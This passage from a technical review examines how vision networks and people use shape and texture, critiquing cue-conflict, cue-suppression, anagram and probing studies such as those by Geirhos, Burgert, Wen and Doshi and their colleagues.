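The human score may also partly reflect the method. People responded by clicking on silhouette icons, and Burgert and colleagues argue that someone unsure of the answer could match the outline in the picture to one on the screen, so they used written class names in their own experiment. The groups given altered instructions clicked on the same icons, so their results can't show whether the icons mattered. Cutler and colleagues had participants press keys instead, and they were still much better at naming shapes than textures. People's ability with shape therefore doesn't depend on the icons, but how far the icons influenced their choices remains unknown.

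A more basic problem is that people may not recognise both cues. Kim and colleagues had 22 people label the shape and the texture of cue-conflict images in an online survey. The participants named the shape correctly in 78% of cases and the texture in 42%. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement in the same way as error consistency. If people used all 16 labels equally often, two people would have agreed on the shape about three-quarters of the time and on the texture about a third of the time.

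Kim and colleagues made a set of pictures that each showed only a shape or only a texture. Another 66 people labelled them, reaching a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. So people can agree about textures when a picture shows them clearly, although this set used classes with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries and cheetahs. The 16 categories in the cue-conflict images came from earlier research on degraded photographs. Many of them have a clear outline but an unremarkable surface. For example, a patch of painted metal could belong to a car or a boat.

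If people had named each cue in proportion to how often they could recognise it, their score would have been 78 / (78 + 42), or 65%. The actual score of 95.9% is far higher, which suggests a real preference for shape, but some of its distance from 50% probably reflects textures that people couldn't identify. This is a rough comparison between different people, some in a laboratory and some at home, but it suggests a simpler reason why people told to name the textures kept choosing shapes: they often couldn't tell what the texture was.

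Style transfer has no setting that makes shape and texture equally visible. Kim and colleagues show a keyboard almost hidden by elephant skin and a bear completely hidden by a texture of clocks. In other pictures, the shape dominates. An average over all the pictures therefore mixes an observer's preference for shape or texture with how visible the program made each one.

The cues also mix, as in the boat that picked up contours of chairs along with their texture. Kim and colleagues looked for such mixing by ranking the classes by how well networks recognised them from each cue. The ranking for shape in the restyled pictures resembled the ranking for edge images but not the one for silhouettes, so the "shape" in these pictures may be closer to local contours than to the global outline. The ranking for texture was also related to the rankings for edges and silhouettes, although pure textures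 should have shown no such relation. Contours carried over with the texture would produce this result, but so would some classes being easier for networks to recognise whatever the cue.

### One score for different abilities

Because the shape-bias score is a ratio, it doesn't depend on how often an observer recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2%, and the other names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Both have a shape-bias score of 80%, but the first recognises neither cue in 90% of pictures, while the second always recognises one of them. An observer who clicks at random would score about 50%, since a random answer is as likely to match the texture as the shape. A score near the middle can therefore mean balanced use of both cues or no recognition of either.

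A model's shape-bias score can also rise while its ability to recognize shapes falls. When Wolff and Wolff shrank the masked objects from 50% to 25% of their original size, ResNet-50's score rose from 87.7% to 89.1%, but the percentage of pictures in which it named the shape fell from 50% to 38%. The score rose only because texture answers fell by a larger proportion than shape answers.

Kim and colleagues propose measuring each cue separately, on pictures that contain only that cue. Their measure is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes. A correct class in first place counts as 1, and one in hundredth place counts as 1/100. They use these averages to compare how well models recognise each cue, as well as which cue they favour. In their view, a preference means little unless the model can recognise each cue on its own.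 Because the pictures contain no conflict between cues, the measure can't show which cue a model follows when both are present.

They also object to the list of permitted answers. If a network ranks rabbit as the most likely class for a picture and cat as the second, but the list includes cat and not rabbit, the experimenter records "cat". Kim and colleagues measured the effect on convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using the original cue-conflict images. With the restricted list, the networks named the shape in 20% of images on average and the texture in 30%. With all 1,000 classes available, they named the shape in only 4% and the texture in 21%, so about three-quarters of their answers matched neither.

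This is a serious objection to treating the score as a measure of what networks recognise, but it does not weaken the claim that they lean towards texture. The averages give a shape-bias score of 40% with the restricted list and 16% with the full one, so the restriction made the networks look less biased towards texture. It was meant to give people and networks the same 16 choices.

The same figures weaken the main argument for restyled pictures, which is that they look natural enough to avoid the domain shift of sketches. Networks that classify three-quarters of the images by neither shape nor texture are clearly not processing them as ordinary photographs. On the single-cue pictures that Kim and colleagues made, with classes chosen for their distinctive shapes or textures, convolutional networks gave the correct shape in 46% of cases and the correct texture in 63%. Still, unfamiliarity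 alone would probably not make networks choose the texture five times as often as the shape. Restyled pictures still reduce domain shift, though they do not remove it, and the networks' tendency to choose texture over shape remains informative, although the filled background accounts for some of it.

People and networks still differ on pictures with texture only on the object, which avoid the problem of the background. Cutler and colleagues tested 125 students with such pictures. The students named the shapes in one block of 160 trials and then the textures in another block of the same length. On the flat silhouettes they named 87% of the shapes and 56% of the textures correctly, while the networks named 35% and 27%. The texture percentage divided by the sum of the two percentages is 56 / (56 + 87), or 39%, for people and 27 / (27 + 35), or 44%, for the networks. These ratios are close, but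 people's absolute accuracy is far higher on both cues.

The ratios don't measure quite the same thing, because the tasks were different. A network gave one answer per picture, so a texture answer ruled out a shape answer. The students knew in advance which cue to name and could do well on both. Their percentages add up to 143%, so their ratio compares two abilities and doesn't measure a preference. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that it can't explain the networks' lower accuracy on shape. Even if every texture answer counted as a correct shape answer, the networks would reach about 62%, well below the students' 87%.

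Their argument shows that these networks, used as they are, recognise such shapes less well than people do, but not how much shape information the networks could use if something directed them to it, as the instructions directed the students. Cutler and colleagues also suggest that the classes in ImageNet encourage attention to texture. A network trained on them has to tell a silky terrier from a soft-coated wheaten terrier, whereas the students only had to tell a bear from a bird.

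## Experiments that remove or rearrange one cue at a time

Experimenters can also measure how much a cue matters without putting it in conflict with another cue. In cue suppression, they weaken one kind of information in a picture, such as texture, and measure how far accuracy falls. Each picture still shows a single object, so every trial has one correct answer and can be included in the analysis.

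Geirhos and colleagues first tested people and networks on greyscale, silhouette and edge versions of their object photographs. The four networks recognised the greyscale pictures about as well as people did, but did worse than people on silhouettes. The gap was even larger on edge images, where domain shift may have caused some of the networks' errors.

The same doubt applies to some degree to every altered picture. Altering a picture removes information and makes it look unfamiliar, and accuracy can fall for either reason. Later experimenters tried to limit this problem by changing photographs less drastically, or by comparing pictures that are equally unfamiliar and differ only in how their parts are arranged.

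### Shuffled and smoothed photographs

Burgert and colleagues tested 20 people and 12 networks on 800 photographs from ImageNet, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. They prepared four altered versions of each photograph in addition to the original.

Burgert and colleagues first cut the photograph into a 3×3 grid of squares, each about 75 pixels wide, and put the squares in random order. This breaks the object's outline and the arrangement of its large parts, so they count it as disrupting global shape. Shuffling the squares of a 6×6 grid, each about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up many of the parts themselves, and they count this as disrupting local shape. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours and gives more weight to those of similar colour. The hairs in a cat's fur differ little in colour, so the filter blends them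 together. Where a dark cat meets a light wall, pixels across the boundary get less weight, so the edge stays fairly sharp. Finally, they converted the photograph to greyscale to remove colour.

Each participant saw only one of a photograph's five versions, so nobody could recognise a shuffled image from having seen the original. The brief exposure and visual noise were the same as in the earlier task with 16 categories, but participants chose from written names and could also click "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a total probability of more than 0.5.

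The results are relative accuracies, meaning accuracy on the altered pictures divided by accuracy on the originals. People named 96.9% of the originals correctly, and a ResNet-50 with basic training named 95.4%.

| Accuracy kept | Global shape cut | Local shape cut | Texture cut | Colour cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
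| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network and MobileNetV3 is a small one. CLIP ViT is a vision transformer trained on 400 million images paired with text. The two ResNet-50 networks have the same architecture but were trained differently. The basic one was trained on ImageNet for 100 passes, and the photographs were varied only by random cropping and mirroring. The one with the modern recipe was trained for 600 passes on photographs that were altered much more, for example by blending two of them or pasting a rectangle from one into another.

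### Why Burgert and colleagues conclude "local shape"

Smoothing away texture reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth, slightly more than the coarse shuffle did. The fine shuffle reduced it by nearly three quarters, although it left the fur, feathers or metal inside each square unchanged. If the network just added up patches of texture wherever they occurred, moving the patches should have made little difference. Burgert and colleagues therefore conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

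This also gives them an alternative explanation for the cue-conflict results. A network that answers "chair" when shown the boat with chair texture may be responding to pieces of chair contour in the picture. On this account, local shape produced many of the answers that Geirhos and colleagues counted as texture answers.

The pattern also held beyond the 800 photographs, when Burgert and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, the network kept 62% of its accuracy after filtering reduced texture and 24% after shuffling reduced local shape. Shuffling lowered accuracy more than filtering in 88% of the classes. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, zebra, spider's web and stone wall, which all have a distinctive surface pattern that fits in a small square.

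Burgert and colleagues also suppressed two cues at once, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and then on other photograph collections. The network kept the most accuracy when only shape remained and less when only texture remained. With only colour, it recognised almost nothing. They found different patterns for medical and satellite images, so the conclusion about local shape applies to photographs of everyday objects.

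### How comparable the cuts are

The fine shuffle removed much more of the shape than the filter removed of the texture. Burgert and colleagues measured both effects on 800 ImageNet photographs. Their texture measure combines variation in brightness within small windows with the amount of fine detail. Their shape measure compares edges and changes in brightness at each position with those in the original. With almost the same settings as in the main experiment, the filter left 52% of the texture and 80% of the shape. The fine shuffle left all of the texture and 18% of the shape.

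The basic ResNet-50 lost 20.5% of its accuracy when the filter removed 48% of the texture, and 72.4% when the shuffle removed 82% of the shape. Dividing each loss by the amount removed gives 0.43 for texture and 0.88 for shape. By this measure, removing local shape still reduces accuracy more, but by a factor of two instead of three and a half. The correction is rough because accuracy need not fall in proportion to the amount removed. For example, a network might classify images well with half the usual texture but fail with a fifth of it.

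The two percentages are also not in the same unit. The shape measure compares images position by position, so it counts an edge as lost even if it has only moved. A square 37 pixels wide can contain a whole eye or the tip of an ear, and shuffling such squares leaves those contours intact. It also breaks up any texture coarser than the squares, such as the broad stripes of a zebra seen from close by, and damages global shape even more than the coarse shuffle does. The filter has a similar problem because it blurs some contours. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that neither alteration isolates a single cue.

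An ordinary Gaussian blur removed more texture than the filter, leaving only 35% of it, but also left only 66% of the shape. When Burgert and colleagues replaced the filter with the blur on several collections of photographs, the general pattern remained the same, which makes it less likely that the filter's weakness alone produced their result.

Shuffling also creates new edges where unrelated squares meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues laid the borders between squares from a shuffled picture over the original, leaving everything else in place. With an 8×8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54.0% of its accuracy on pictures with only these lines and 6.9% on shuffled pictures. With a 4×4 grid, it kept 80.9% with only the lines and 54.8% with shuffling. The lines account for part of the loss, either because they look unfamiliar or because they interrupt contours, but displacing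 the parts causes a large further loss.

The control also makes the results of different networks harder to compare. ConvNeXtV2 kept 91.1% of its accuracy with the lines of the 8×8 grid, and the ResNet-50 with modern training kept 55.4%. Some networks are evidently less sensitive to artificial edges, and their training may be one reason. Pasting rectangles into photographs during training trains a network to tolerate borders like those that shuffling creates. Burgert and colleagues mention this similarity between training and test as a limitation. The rise from 27.6% to 61.8% with modern training may therefore overstate how much less the network depends on local shape.

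### Which photographs and which answers count

A ResNet-50 had classified most of the 800 photographs with especially high confidence. Burgert and colleagues added others by hand only where there were too few such photographs, for airplanes, knives and ovens. A photograph that produces such confidence probably contains several strong cues, so a network can lose one and still give the right answer. This would make the network appear less dependent on each cue than it is when classifying ordinary photographs.

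The test with all 1,000 classes suggests that the choice of task and photographs affects the loss from the texture cut more than the loss from the local shape cut. The texture loss was 38% in that test, compared with 20.5% on the selected photographs, while the shape loss rose only from 72.4% to 76%. The finer classes may explain the larger texture loss as well as the less selective photographs do. A network has to use details of the coat to tell dog breeds apart, but not to tell a dog from a truck.

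The rule for correct answers was also stricter for networks than for people. A person who was only 40% sure could still click on the right name, but a network that gave the right category a probability of 0.4 was marked wrong. Burgert and colleagues repeated the analysis, taking the most probable category as the network's answer. The basic ResNet-50 then kept 36.1% after the local shape cut and 84.0% after the texture cut. ConvNeXtV2 kept 74.8% and 95.6%, close to the human figures of 76.3% and 97.9%. The order of the cues stayed the same, but part of the gap between people and networks came from the scoring.

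Even with this change, the basic network depended on texture far more than people did. Under the original rule, people lost 2.1% of their accuracy to the filter and the network lost 20.5%, nearly ten times as much. For the local shape cut, the network lost about three times as much as people. In percentage points, however, the gap between the network and people was larger for local shape (48.7) than for texture (18.4). Ratios are unstable when one of the losses is close to zero, so they don't show that texture is the main difference. But they do show that the network relies on texture unusually heavily compared with people, which the summary "local shape, not texture" leaves out because it describes only which cue matters most to the network.

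### Dependence on a cue and preference for it

Cue suppression and cue conflict measure different things, so their results can differ without either being wrong. Suppose a network adds up points for each class. The right class gets three points from texture and two from shape, and no wrong class gets more than one point from whatever remains in an altered picture. The right class still wins by at least two to one without texture and three to one without shape, so a suppression experiment would find that the network depends on neither cue. But if a picture combines a cat's shape with an elephant's texture, "elephant" wins by three to two. Texture wins every such conflict, so the network's shape-bias score is zero.

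Real networks are more complicated, but they too can have more than one sufficient cue in an ordinary photograph. Burgert and colleagues likewise argue that a network may follow the more conspicuous cue when cues conflict and depend on another in normal images. Yet their paper's title denies that the networks are "biased towards texture", a claim that Geirhos and colleagues based on choices between conflicting cues. The suppression experiment gives good evidence that a ResNet-50 does not recognise photographs from loose patches of texture alone, but it can't show which cue the network would follow when two cues disagree.

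Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local texture with global shape, and Burgert and colleagues contrasted local shape with texture, but both describe ordinary networks as using mainly local information. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy on the coarse shuffle, presumably because a square 75 pixels wide can contain most of a dog's face, so the shuffle is not a demanding test of global shape. Showing that an observer uses the whole object requires pictures in which the arrangement of the parts matters for identifying it.

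### Silhouettes with mismatched halves

Baker and colleagues concluded in 2018 that networks trained to recognise objects encode pieces of contour and the relations between neighbouring pieces, but don't seem to represent global shape at all. Baker and Elder (2022) tested this with animal silhouettes in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*. "Configural" refers to how the parts of an object fit together.

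Researchers cut animal silhouettes in two along a horizontal line, flipped the lower half of each and rejoined the halves to make what they call a "Frankenstein". It still has the animal's head, legs and most of its contour, but the legs may point the wrong way or stand under the wrong end of the body. They also made a fragmented silhouette, which keeps the local features but separates the animal into two adjacent pieces.

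*MindSet* reports that people recognised far fewer animals in both altered versions than in the whole silhouettes, whereas the networks did about equally well on whole silhouettes and Frankensteins. Domain shift is a poor explanation for this difference, because both kinds of picture are black shapes on a plain background and should be about equally unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs. The simplest explanation is that the networks responded to pieces of contour that appear in both kinds of picture, and that how the halves fitted together had little effect.

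The test has weaknesses, some of which Doshi and colleagues describe in their later work on global shape. Flipping the lower half changes almost nothing if the animal looks symmetrical, as it would from the front. A black silhouette can also hide small changes in arrangement. And a network that recognises few whole silhouettes has little accuracy to lose, so equal scores on intact and altered silhouettes are most informative for networks that do well on the intact ones.

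A related way to separate the whole from its details is to treat a silhouette's outline as a sum of waves. The slow waves, or low shape frequencies, describe its overall form, and the fast ones add small bumps and corners. In *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase of shape features*, Baker, Wilder and Elder describe people as much more sensitive to the low frequencies than networks trained on ImageNet. In their own experiment, 68 people sorted animal silhouettes into nine categories after a filter had smoothed the outlines, removing details that could identify an animal by themselves but leaving its overall form.

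People can also recognise an object from separate pieces of its contour by joining them into a shape, an ability called contour integration. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in 50 people and more than 1,000 models, using pictures of objects at various levels of fragmentation. According to a later summary by Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026), the pictures were black and white and showed objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels.

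People were highly accurate even with few pieces of contour. Most models performed barely above chance, and adding more contour helped them much less than it helped people. Only models trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy. This suggests that ordinary networks are poor at combining separated pieces, but fragmented drawings are also very unlike photographs. Five billion images probably include many drawings, so the models trained on them may have done better partly because they had seen drawings before, as well as because they could join contours better.

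Lonnqvist and colleagues also found that training a model to integrate contours gave it a high shape-bias score. But a model could avoid texture answers by using some other cue, so a high score doesn't show that a model integrates contours.

### Whether resisting a change of style means seeing the whole

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) examined that possibility in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?* They used the texture synthesis method of Gatys and colleagues to make two scrambled versions of each of 2,400 ImageNet photographs. A photograph of an owl, for example, becomes two pictures with eyes, feathers and pieces of wing in different places.

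Each trial presents the photograph with its two scrambled versions, and the observer picks the odd one out. The 32 human participants saw the three pictures for 800 milliseconds and had another 1.2 seconds to answer. They chose the intact photograph in 85.5% of trials, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

To test a network, the experimenters took its final-layer feature values for each of the three pictures. They measured the difference between each pair of pictures as one minus the cosine similarity of their feature values, and counted the picture with the largest average difference from the other two as the network's choice. If a network recorded only which features occur, and not where, its feature values for the three pictures would be almost equally similar, and it would do little better than chance.

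The table compares these results with shape-bias scores from cue-conflict images. The score for the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet comes from Geirhos and colleagues, and the others from Wen and colleagues. ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L are small, medium and large vision transformers, trained on labelled images unless the table names another method.

| Model | Shape-bias score | Odd one out correct |
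|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 21.4% | 69.4% |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 81% | 52.6% |
| ViT-S | 37.7% | 70.9% |
| ViT-B | 43.1% | 54.8% |
| ViT-L | 53.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-B, trained with DINO | not tested | 74.9% |
| ViT-B, trained as a masked autoencoder | not tested | 93.7% |

The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had by far the highest shape-bias score and the lowest accuracy at finding the intact photograph. Among the transformers, higher shape-bias scores also did not go with higher accuracy. Wen and colleagues conclude that a network can resist changes of style without being sensitive to global structure.

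They used sensitivity maps, which mark the pixels whose values most affect a network's output, to look for what such a network uses instead. In a picture of an owl, a ResNet-50 trained with restyled images was sensitive mainly to local details such as a single eye. An eye remains recognisable in many painting styles, so a network can use it to name a restyled owl without using the positions of the wings and body. This fits Burgert and colleagues' argument that "shape or texture" leaves out local shape, although a few maps can't show how often a network uses such details.

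A training experiment provides stronger evidence that the two abilities are separate. Wen and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 1,000 extra classes, one for the scrambled version of each ImageNet class, so it had to learn to tell an owl from a scrambled owl. Its accuracy on the odd-one-out test rose from 69.4% to 98.6%, but it named only 24.9% of restyled ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 26.1% for the standard network. Adding restyled pictures to ordinary training instead doubled accuracy on restyled pictures to 52.2%, but raised the odd-one-out result only to 73.3%. A network trained with both scrambled and restyled pictures reached 52.2% on restyled pictures and 98.7% on the odd-one-out test.

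Those last results also show that training on restyled pictures doesn't always make a network less sensitive to structure. The Stylized-ImageNet network, which scored low, had trained only on restyled pictures, whereas the network that reached 73.3% had trained on both ordinary and restyled ones.

A network may pick out the intact photograph without recognising its shape, by detecting signs that a program made the other two. This is a particular concern for the network that reached 98.6%, because it had trained on scrambled pictures from a faster version of the same program. People could likewise look for the one picture that makes sense, a risk that Wen and colleagues tried to reduce in their design. The method also makes the three pictures alike in the features of a VGG network, which may put networks with similar features at a disadvantage.

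The masked autoencoder scored eight percentage points higher than people on the odd-one-out test, which shows how much this test can differ from ordinary recognition. A masked autoencoder learns without labels by filling in hidden parts of images, a task that requires information about where each patch belongs. Wen and colleagues trained a small network to read a patch's position from the transformer's features. Position was easy to recover from the masked autoencoder even in late layers, but became much harder to recover in the transformer trained on labels. The masked autoencoder retains layout information well, but the odd-one-out test did not require it to identify what the layout represented.

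### Two objects from the same patches

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) devised a test that requires naming the object. They made pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair built from the same 16 square patches. In one pair, the patches form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. The two pictures contain the same colours and details within each patch, so they differ only in how the patches fit together.

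The pictures came from a diffusion model, which starts with noise and removes a little at a time to produce an image that fits a written description. At each step, the program calculated what to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf. It then put the patches in their other order and calculated what to remove to make that picture look more like an elephant. It returned the second correction to the original order, combined the two corrections and repeated the process. The descriptions specified paintings in plain black paint on a grey background, which kept differences in surface and colour small.

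The pictures show nine kinds of object. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly, and its Configural Shape Score is the percentage of pairs it gets right. Random guessing would succeed on one pair in 81, or 1.2%. A model that ignored the order of the patches would give the same answer to both pictures in a pair. It could name half of the pictures correctly, but it would score zero because the two pictures in a pair show different kinds of object.

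Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.67%, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on labelled images, scored 23.61%. The highest scores came from self-supervised transformers, which learn from images without labels, and transformers trained to match images with text. DINOv2-B/14, a self-supervised model, scored 61.11%, and SigLIP, which was trained to match images with text, scored 77.78%. The best models approached the human score.

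SigLIP scored more than three times as high on the anagrams as the transformer trained on labels, although it named slightly fewer ImageNet pictures correctly (74.96% against 76.35%). Its advantage therefore doesn't come from higher accuracy on photographs. Nor does it come from the use of a transformer, because both models are transformers of about the same size. Their training differs in the amount and kind of images as well as in the use of text, and this comparison can't separate those influences.

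All of these percentages fit a test of 72 pairs, the number of ordered pairs of different categories that can be made from nine. If the test had 72 pairs, ResNet-50 would have solved 12 and the transformer trained on labels 17, a difference too small to rank them with confidence. SigLIP would have solved 56, a convincing lead over both.

A model might succeed without seeing the whole object by using the small features that form where two patches meet. Doshi and colleagues tested this with BagNets, whose small receptive fields can cover a border between patches but not a large part of the object. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so border features do not seem to be enough. But BagNets might also do badly because the pictures are paintings, a problem that the test shares with silhouettes and edge images. Models trained on enormous collections from the internet have probably seen more paintings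 than a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which could account for some of their lead.

The anagram results are consistent with Wen and colleagues' findings about the shape-bias score. Training on restyled images raised that score considerably but had little or no effect on how many anagram pairs a network solved. The same was true of training on images with small changes designed to cause errors, and of allowing only the most active units in each layer to pass on their values. Across all the models, the shape-bias and anagram scores had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. In a separate test, the degree to which models relied on the object rather than its background had a correlation of 0.76 with the anagram score and 0.32 with the shape-bias score.

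Doshi and colleagues also limited where patches in DINOv2's middle layers could draw information from. When they allowed only neighbours one or two patches away, the model solved far fewer anagrams. When they blocked those neighbours and allowed only more distant patches, its score hardly changed. DINOv2 is therefore unlikely to solve the anagrams from local details, since its score would then have fallen more from losing nearby patches than distant ones. The transformer trained on labels depended less on distant patches.

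The networks' features show a similar contrast. In ResNet-50, two anagrams made from the same patches had more similar features at every layer than two pictures of the same animal made from different patches. The early layers of EVA-CLIP, another model trained on images and text, showed the same pattern. But in its late layers, two wolves made from different patches had more similar features than a wolf and an elephant made from the same patches.

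## What shape and texture information the networks hold inside

A network that classifies an image of a cat with elephant skin as "elephant" may still encode the cat's outline in its layers. The classification shows only which cue determined the output. Researchers who study networks' internal features therefore ask whether those features contain shape information, whether the readout uses it, and whether local information alone would be enough to classify photographs. The answers can differ for the same network.

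### How far local features go

Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer, and it was almost as accurate as the full network. A linear classifier takes a weighted sum of its inputs for each class. It can't build complicated features, so high accuracy means that the layer already represents the class in a simple form. Classifiers trained on earlier layers were less accurate. Gatys and colleagues consider the last layer's result unsurprising, because a network that has to recognise a dog anywhere in a picture doesn't benefit from tying the class to a position.

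However, the units in that layer can already cover much of an object's outline, and there is little position information left to discard because five pooling steps have shrunk a 224-pixel image to a 7×7 grid. The layer holds 512 maps of 49 values each, or 25,088 numbers, while its Gram matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, so the classifier still had a very rich description of the object.

BagNets give a stricter test, because each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) builds them by replacing most of the 3×3 filters in ResNet-50 with 1×1 filters, which cover a single position. This limits the receptive fields to 9, 17 or 33 pixels. The network turns each patch into 2,048 feature values, a linear classifier uses these to score the patch for every class,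 and the scores averaged over all patches determine the answer. The average ignores how the patches are arranged, so an image of five loose wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle.

A BagNet with 17-pixel patches had the correct class among its top five predictions for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about as often as AlexNet. The figure was 70.0% with the smallest patches and 87.6% with 33-pixel patches, which each cover about 2% of the image's area. A high ImageNet score therefore doesn't prove that a network relates the parts of an object to one another. Wider receptive fields do help, though, since an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 92.9% on the same lenient measure.

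The results also don't show that the patches are useful because of their texture. Brendel and Bethge could trace exactly how much each patch contributed, and most of the evidence lay around the shapes of objects or on parts such as an animal's eyes and legs. The BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks, which are a local shape, and grooms by the place where the suit meets the neck. Anglers in the training photographs hold up the tench, a large fish, so the BagNets recognised it by fingers against a greenish background, which are part of neither the fish's shape nor its texture.

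Brendel and Bethge built the BagNets so that they couldn't use larger structures, which leaves open whether ordinary networks work in the same way. In one of several comparisons between the two kinds of network, they scrambled photographs with the texture synthesis method of Gatys and colleagues. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise. But the method preserves the features of a VGG network, which gave VGG-16 an advantage, and it doesn't work well with the features of ResNet or DenseNet.

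Another test measured whether distant parts of an image affect each other's contribution to the class score. Brendel and Bethge covered small squares one at a time, added up the resulting changes in the score, and compared the total with the change when they covered all the squares together. In a BagNet, the two are equal if the squares are far enough apart, because each patch adds to the score independently. In VGG-16, they were nearly equal for squares more than about 30 pixels apart. They differed more in deeper networks, so those networks must combine information across larger distances.

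The same difference appeared when Brendel and Bethge covered the 100 squares of 8×8 pixels that mattered most to a BagNet, about an eighth of the image. The average probability of the leading class fell to 0.15 in VGG-16, 0.26 in ResNet-50 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. Covering squares chosen using a BagNet lowered this probability more than covering squares chosen with four standard methods that inspect the tested network itself. Ordinary networks evidently depend on many of the same parts of the image as BagNets, but they may use them differently, since a network can treat an eye as evidence by itself or as part of a face.

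### Reading shape out of the layers

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether networks contain information that can't be seen in their answers. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, they trained linear classifiers on the activations that the cue-conflict images of Geirhos and colleagues produced in AlexNet and ResNet-50, keeping the networks' own weights fixed. One classifier learned to name each image's shape and another its texture, from the same 16 categories.

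In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifiers named the shape in 77.9% of pictures and the texture in 65.6%. In ResNet-50, just before it averages its maps over all positions, they named the shape in 66.2% and the texture in 80.9%. When Hermann and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks in the ordinary way, the networks named the shape in only 17.5% and 13.5% of such pictures. Much of the shape information was available to these networks but did not determine their answers.

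The networks also lose some shape information before they choose a class. The accuracy for shape fell through the later layers of AlexNet, which combine features from all positions to choose a class, and across ResNet-50's averaging step. Hermann and colleagues infer that the classification layers remove shape information. ResNet-50's averaging step has no trainable weights, so the loss there comes from the architecture. The step discards positions and also reduces the number of values the classifier receives from 49 per map to one.

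AlexNet's 77.9% is almost exactly the rate at which people named the shape in these pictures, but the two figures aren't equivalent, because the classifier was trained on restyled pictures labelled by shape, while the people received no feedback on such pictures. The result also doesn't show what kind of shape information AlexNet holds. A classifier could learn to name a cat from the contour of an ear or from the outline of the whole animal.

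Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, tried to estimate how much of a network's capacity goes to each cue. They restyled photographs of single objects with five textures and then formed pairs. Two pictures made from the same photograph of a bird, one with each of two textures, share a shape. A bird and a car restyled with the same texture share a texture. If a unit responds to shape, its response to one member of a shape pair should predict its response to the other, whatever the texture. They measured this with the correlation ρ between a unit's responses across many pairs. Under a simplifying assumption about how the responses vary, it sets a minimum for the information that the two responses share:

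MI ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²)

The minimum is zero when the correlation is zero and rises steeply as the correlation approaches one. Islam and colleagues added up the correlations for each cue and converted the totals into shares of the layer's 2,048 units. They put units assigned to neither cue into a remainder.

| Network | Units for shape | Units for texture |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 276 | 841 |
| BagNet-33 | 284 | 825 |
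| ResNet-50 | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-152 | 371 | 661 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 536 | 477 |

The order is as expected, but the numbers come from a softmax formula, not from counting identifiable units. The formula gives every cue a share above zero, so even a network without any shape information would be assigned some "shape units". BagNet-9, which is limited to image patches nine pixels wide, is assigned 276, only 73 fewer than ResNet-50. Those 276 must reflect small contours, the formula itself or both. The differences between networks are therefore more informative than the totals.

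Islam and colleagues also measured these shares in each of ResNet-50's five stages. The share for shape rose from 12.5% in the first stage to 15.3% in the fourth and 17.0% in the fifth, while the share for texture fell from 42.2% to 33.8%. They conclude that most shape information sits in the last stage. The fifth stage does have the most shape units, but partly because it has twice as many units overall as the fourth. Training on Stylized-ImageNet barely changed the first three stages but raised the share for shape in the fifth to 26.2%. The early layers apparently work equally well for recognition by shape or by texture.

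Islam and colleagues also tested how completely a network represents an object's silhouette. They kept the network's weights fixed and trained a small add-on network to predict, from its features, which pixels belonged to the object and the class of each pixel. For one restyled image of a bird, a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet gave the right class, but the add-on recovered only part of the bird's silhouette and assigned some of its pixels to other classes. A network can therefore choose the class that matches the shape without representing the whole object. This agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that networks can recognize restyled objects by relying on details such as an eye.

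### Different images with the same activations

Another way to study a layer is to look for differences that it ignores. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues recorded a network's activations for a photograph at one stage, then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. They call the result a model metamer. Every later stage computes its values from the matched one, so the network puts the metamer in the same class as the photograph. People should do the same if they ignore the same differences as the network.

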